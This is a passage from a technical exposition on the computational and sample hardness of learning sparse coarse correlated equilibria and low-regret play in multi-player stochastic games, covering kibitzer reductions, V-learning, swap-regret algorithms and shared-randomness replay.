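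A best reply to a forecast with error d earns at most 2d less than a best reply to the truth. By assumption, at every odd step at least one player could gain more than 8ε from a best reply to the truth. After subtracting both players' losses and dividing by H, the two deviations together gain more than

4ε − 2√(log K / H).

For K ≤ exp(ε²H), this is at least 2ε, so one player gains more than ε and the mixture is not an ε-CCE. (The paper prints 4ε where this argument has 8ε, but its proof bounds the sum of the two players' gains, not the gain of either one. The difference does not affect the hardness.)

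So if PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm solves SparseCCE for two players and Markov policies. The theorem covers lists of length |G|^C and a permitted gain of |G|^(−1/C) for any constant C above 4, where |G| is now the size of the stochastic game. With C = 5 and a size of 100,000, the permitted gain is 0.1, so the result applies even at moderate accuracy. For a small permitted gain that stays constant as the game grows, Foster and colleagues need the stronger hypothesis "ETH for PPAD".

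The argument depends on a long horizon, because the deviating player must have time to recognise the policy and then profit from it. At ε = 0.1, exp(ε²H) is about 5 × 10⁸ for H = 2,000 but only 1.1 for H = 10, so the argument rules out almost nothing at the shorter horizon.

### Policies that punish deviations

The two-player theorem assumes the players use Markov policies in each episode. If the policies on the list had memory, they could respond to a deviation by lowering the deviator's rewards for the rest of the episode. This threat might make the mixture an equilibrium even if none of its policies plays a Nash equilibrium of G.

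Foster and colleagues remove the threat by adding a third player, the kibitzer, which Christian Borgs and others used in 2008 to prove a similar result for repeated games. At every step, the kibitzer names one of the two original players and an action for that player. The kibitzer receives what the named player would have gained by switching to the action, and the named player loses the same amount. The other original player receives zero, so the three rewards add up to zero (apart from a tiny term explained below).

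The kibitzer can always keep its expected reward from falling far below zero by forecasting the others' actions and recommending a best reply. An original player can do the same by playing a best reply, since it then loses almost nothing to the kibitzer. In an ε-CCE, therefore, no player earns much less than zero, and since the rewards sum to zero, no player earns much more. Even the kibitzer's best advice can then barely improve on the original players' actions, so at most steps of a typical episode the two original players are close to a Nash equilibrium of G.

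With history-dependent policies there are too many histories to check one by one, so the search for the Nash equilibrium simulates an episode in which the kibitzer deviates, using the aggregating algorithm to choose the advice. The simulation makes the search randomised, so the theorem needs the slightly stronger assumption that even randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD (PPAD ⊄ RP). Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm solves SparseCCE for three players, even if their policies use memory.

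The three-player game has a single state. The tiny extra term encodes the players' actions in the last digits of their rewards, so each player can learn what the others did. The horizon H is again roughly equal to the number of actions. If each original player has n actions, H is the power of two that is at least n and less than 2n.

With one state, PLL needs only H + 1 epochs, so the players can find an equilibrium in polynomial time even with Brown's scheme. However, no polynomial-time algorithm lets them play these games with low regret. The hardness of low-regret play therefore does not come from having to find and revisit rare states, which caused the exponential bound for PLL.

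The case of two players with history-dependent policies still seems to be open. The same reduction is unlikely to work there, because Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games can be computed in polynomial time. Michael Littman and Peter Stone found an algorithm in 2005 that computes exact equilibria when the game is repeated forever, and Foster and colleagues note that it extends to a finite number of rounds.

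### Many players in an unknown game

For a fixed number of players, the obstacle is computation, because players with unlimited computing power could estimate the game from a polynomial number of episodes, calculate a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on.

The number of samples is also an obstacle when there are many players. Foster and colleagues consider an algorithm that can query a simulator for the exact rewards and transition probabilities at any state, step and joint action. With m + 1 players and small constants c and ε, the algorithm needs at least 2^Ω(m) queries to find a list of fewer than exp(cm) product policies that is an ε/(10m)-CCE. This bound requires no assumption about PPAD and holds however much the algorithm computes.

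The proof again uses a kibitzer. Aviad Rubinstein had shown that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game with m players, each with two actions, takes 2^Ω(m) queries to the game's payoffs. One query to the stochastic game's simulator requires at most two such payoff queries, so a fast algorithm for SparseCCE would contradict Rubinstein's bound. The horizon in this construction is of order m⁵, or 131,072 steps for m = 10.

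Players who learn from complete episodes make only polynomially many queries per episode, so they need exponentially many episodes for everyone to have regret this low. In a one-shot game under bandit feedback, by contrast, a single player's regret bound does not depend on the number of players.

### What this means for V-learning

The 2021 papers on V-learning left open whether the policies players use while learning already give each player low regret. Golowich raises this question in his lecture notes and answers that they do not.

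V-learning runs in polynomial time and its players use product Markov policies, so if every player's regret were always low, the list of these policies would solve SparseCCE. By the two-player theorem, at least one player must therefore have high regret in some games, unless PPAD = P. The argument doesn't identify such a game or which player has high regret in it.

V-learning outputs an equilibrium in the same games, but that equilibrium is far from sparse. Foster and colleagues write it as a mixture of product policies by fixing every random draw of the replay in advance, which gives up to K^(KHS+1) policies. In the toy game with S = 3, A = 2 and H = 4, V-learning's bound for a CCE at ε = 0.1 per step is about 38,400 episodes. With K = 38,400, the maximum number of policies has about 2.1 million digits.

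### Low regret against deviations without memory

Low regret is possible if it only has to hold against Markov policies. Liad Erez and others proved this in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022).

The gain from a deviation at each state-step pair is weighted by how often the deviating player would reach that pair. These weights depend on the other players' policies, so they change from episode to episode, and the learner doesn't know them. Follow-the-regularised-leader, which V-learning uses, can have linear regret even when such weights change very little in total. Erez and colleagues instead use Blum and Mansour's construction with copies of optimistic mirror descent, which adapts to slowly changing weights. If every player uses it, the policies change slowly, and so do the weights.

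The players also give every action a probability of at least γ. Leaving out other factors, the movement of the policies adds √K/γ to the regret and the forced exploration adds γK. With γ of order K^(−1/4), both terms are of order K^(3/4). Each player's swap regret is then at most of order

m·H^3.5·√S·A²·K^(3/4),

up to logarithmic factors. (The paper prints H³ because it counts a state separately at every step.) The average regret over an episode falls below ε after about m⁴H¹⁴S²A⁸/ε⁴ episodes. In the toy game with two players, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes at 0.1 per step, ignoring constants.

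This result requires full feedback, meaning the exact value of every action at every pair. If players see only their own path and losses, Erez and colleagues assume that every joint Markov policy reaches every state with probability at least β. The players then hold their policies fixed for a block of episodes while they estimate the values. Swap regret is of order K^(8/9), and the number of episodes grows as

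H²⁵S³A¹⁴m⁶/(βε⁹).

This is polynomial in H for a fixed β, but in the toy game it is about 4 × 10²⁶ episodes even with β = 1/3, more than PLL's bound of 5 × 10¹⁹. The assumption on β is also much stronger than fast mixing, which only concerns random play. The two-step game with Chicken violates the assumption on β, because players who stay out never reach Chicken.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* says that Erez and colleagues' sublinear regret result is limited to games in which players don't affect one another's transitions. In their 2022 text, that restriction applies only to a stronger bound, of order log K.

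Foster and colleagues give a small example in which a player has no regret against Markov policies but could still earn more. The game has one state, two steps and two actions, 1 and 2. Player 1 earns 1/2 at the first step if player 2 plays action 1, and 1/2 at the second step if their actions match. Suppose player 2 plays action 1 throughout half of the episodes and action 2 throughout the others, in random order. Every Markov policy earns player 1 an average of 1/2, so whichever ones it plays, its regret against Markov policies is zero on average. But player 1 can tell from its first reward which action player 2 will play at the second step. If it uses that information to match every time, it earns an average of 3/4.

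The same gap explains why the hard two-player game is easy for Markov deviations. Actions in that game don't affect later rewards, so an ordinary one-shot learner at each odd step is enough. The convergence result for single-controller games also covers only Markov deviations.

Competing with policies that use memory greatly increases regret, even if one ignores computation. In DORIS, a 2022 algorithm by Wenhao Zhan and others, every player reveals its policy after each episode. Its regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies it competes with. With S = 3, A = 2 and H = 10, that logarithm is SH log A, or about 21, for deterministic Markov policies, but more than (SA)^(H−1), or about ten million, for history-dependent policies.

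### Playing the output with shared randomness

If the players share random bits, they can learn an equilibrium first and then play it. Brown does this with PLL and FastPLL. After the algorithm stops, the players receive the same random number w at each step. Each plays the w-th action in its own record for the current pair, so together they repeat one of their past joint actions.

Let X be PLL's bound on the number of episodes without its factor of 1/ε⁶. A player can lose up to H in each learning episode and up to εH in each later one, so its total regret over K episodes is at most about

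H·X/ε⁶ + εHK.

Choosing ε = (X/K)^(1/7) balances the two terms and gives regret of order K^(6/7). The same calculation for FastPLL, whose bound has 1/ε⁴, gives K^(4/5). (Brown's formula for FastPLL's ε has a positive power of γ, which would make rare states an advantage. The power should be negative.)

Foster and colleagues point out that V-learning and SPoCMAR can be used the same way. The table follows from the bounds in earlier sections, with constants and logarithms dropped. Its last column gives the number of episodes until average regret falls to 0.1 per step in the toy game, with γ = 1/3 for FastPLL.

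| Algorithm | Regret | Factor in H | Toy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLL | K^(6/7) | H^(20/7)·(S+1)^(H/7) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| FastPLL | K^(4/5) | H^(12/5), and γ^(−1/5) | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| SPoCMAR | K^(3/4) | H^(11/4) | 9 × 10⁹ |
| V-learning | K^(2/3) | H² | 4 × 10⁵ |

The first two rows give bounds on swap regret, and the last two give bounds on ordinary regret. PLL's bound grows as K^(6/7), but it is no better than the trivial bound, a loss of H in every episode, until K exceeds the exponentially large threshold X. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, X is about 9 × 10²⁹. V-learning's bound has no such exponential factor, so shared randomness makes low regret possible in a number of episodes polynomial in H.

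These guarantees don't contradict the hardness of SparseCCE, because they average a policy's value over the shared bits. Once the bits are drawn, each episode of the replay follows a product policy, so K episodes give a list of K product policies. If no player could gain by choosing a history-dependent policy after seeing that list, the list would be a sparse CCE, and the players would have solved SparseCCE. Low regret here means that no policy chosen without knowledge of the bits would have done much better.

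### Independent play at an exponential price

Without shared bits, players can still reach low regret against deviations with memory, but the number of episodes they need grows exponentially with H. The layered algorithm in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* achieves this under full feedback. Halving the most a player can gain by deviating takes about 20 times as many episodes when H = 4 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

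For any fixed horizon H, this rate is polynomial. The hardness theorems allow this because they use games whose length grows with the number of actions. The algorithm plays product Markov policies, so the two-player theorem applies to it. Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm of this type can be polynomial in both H and the other parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues still cited the 2023 result in October 2026 as ruling out efficient independent no-regret learning.
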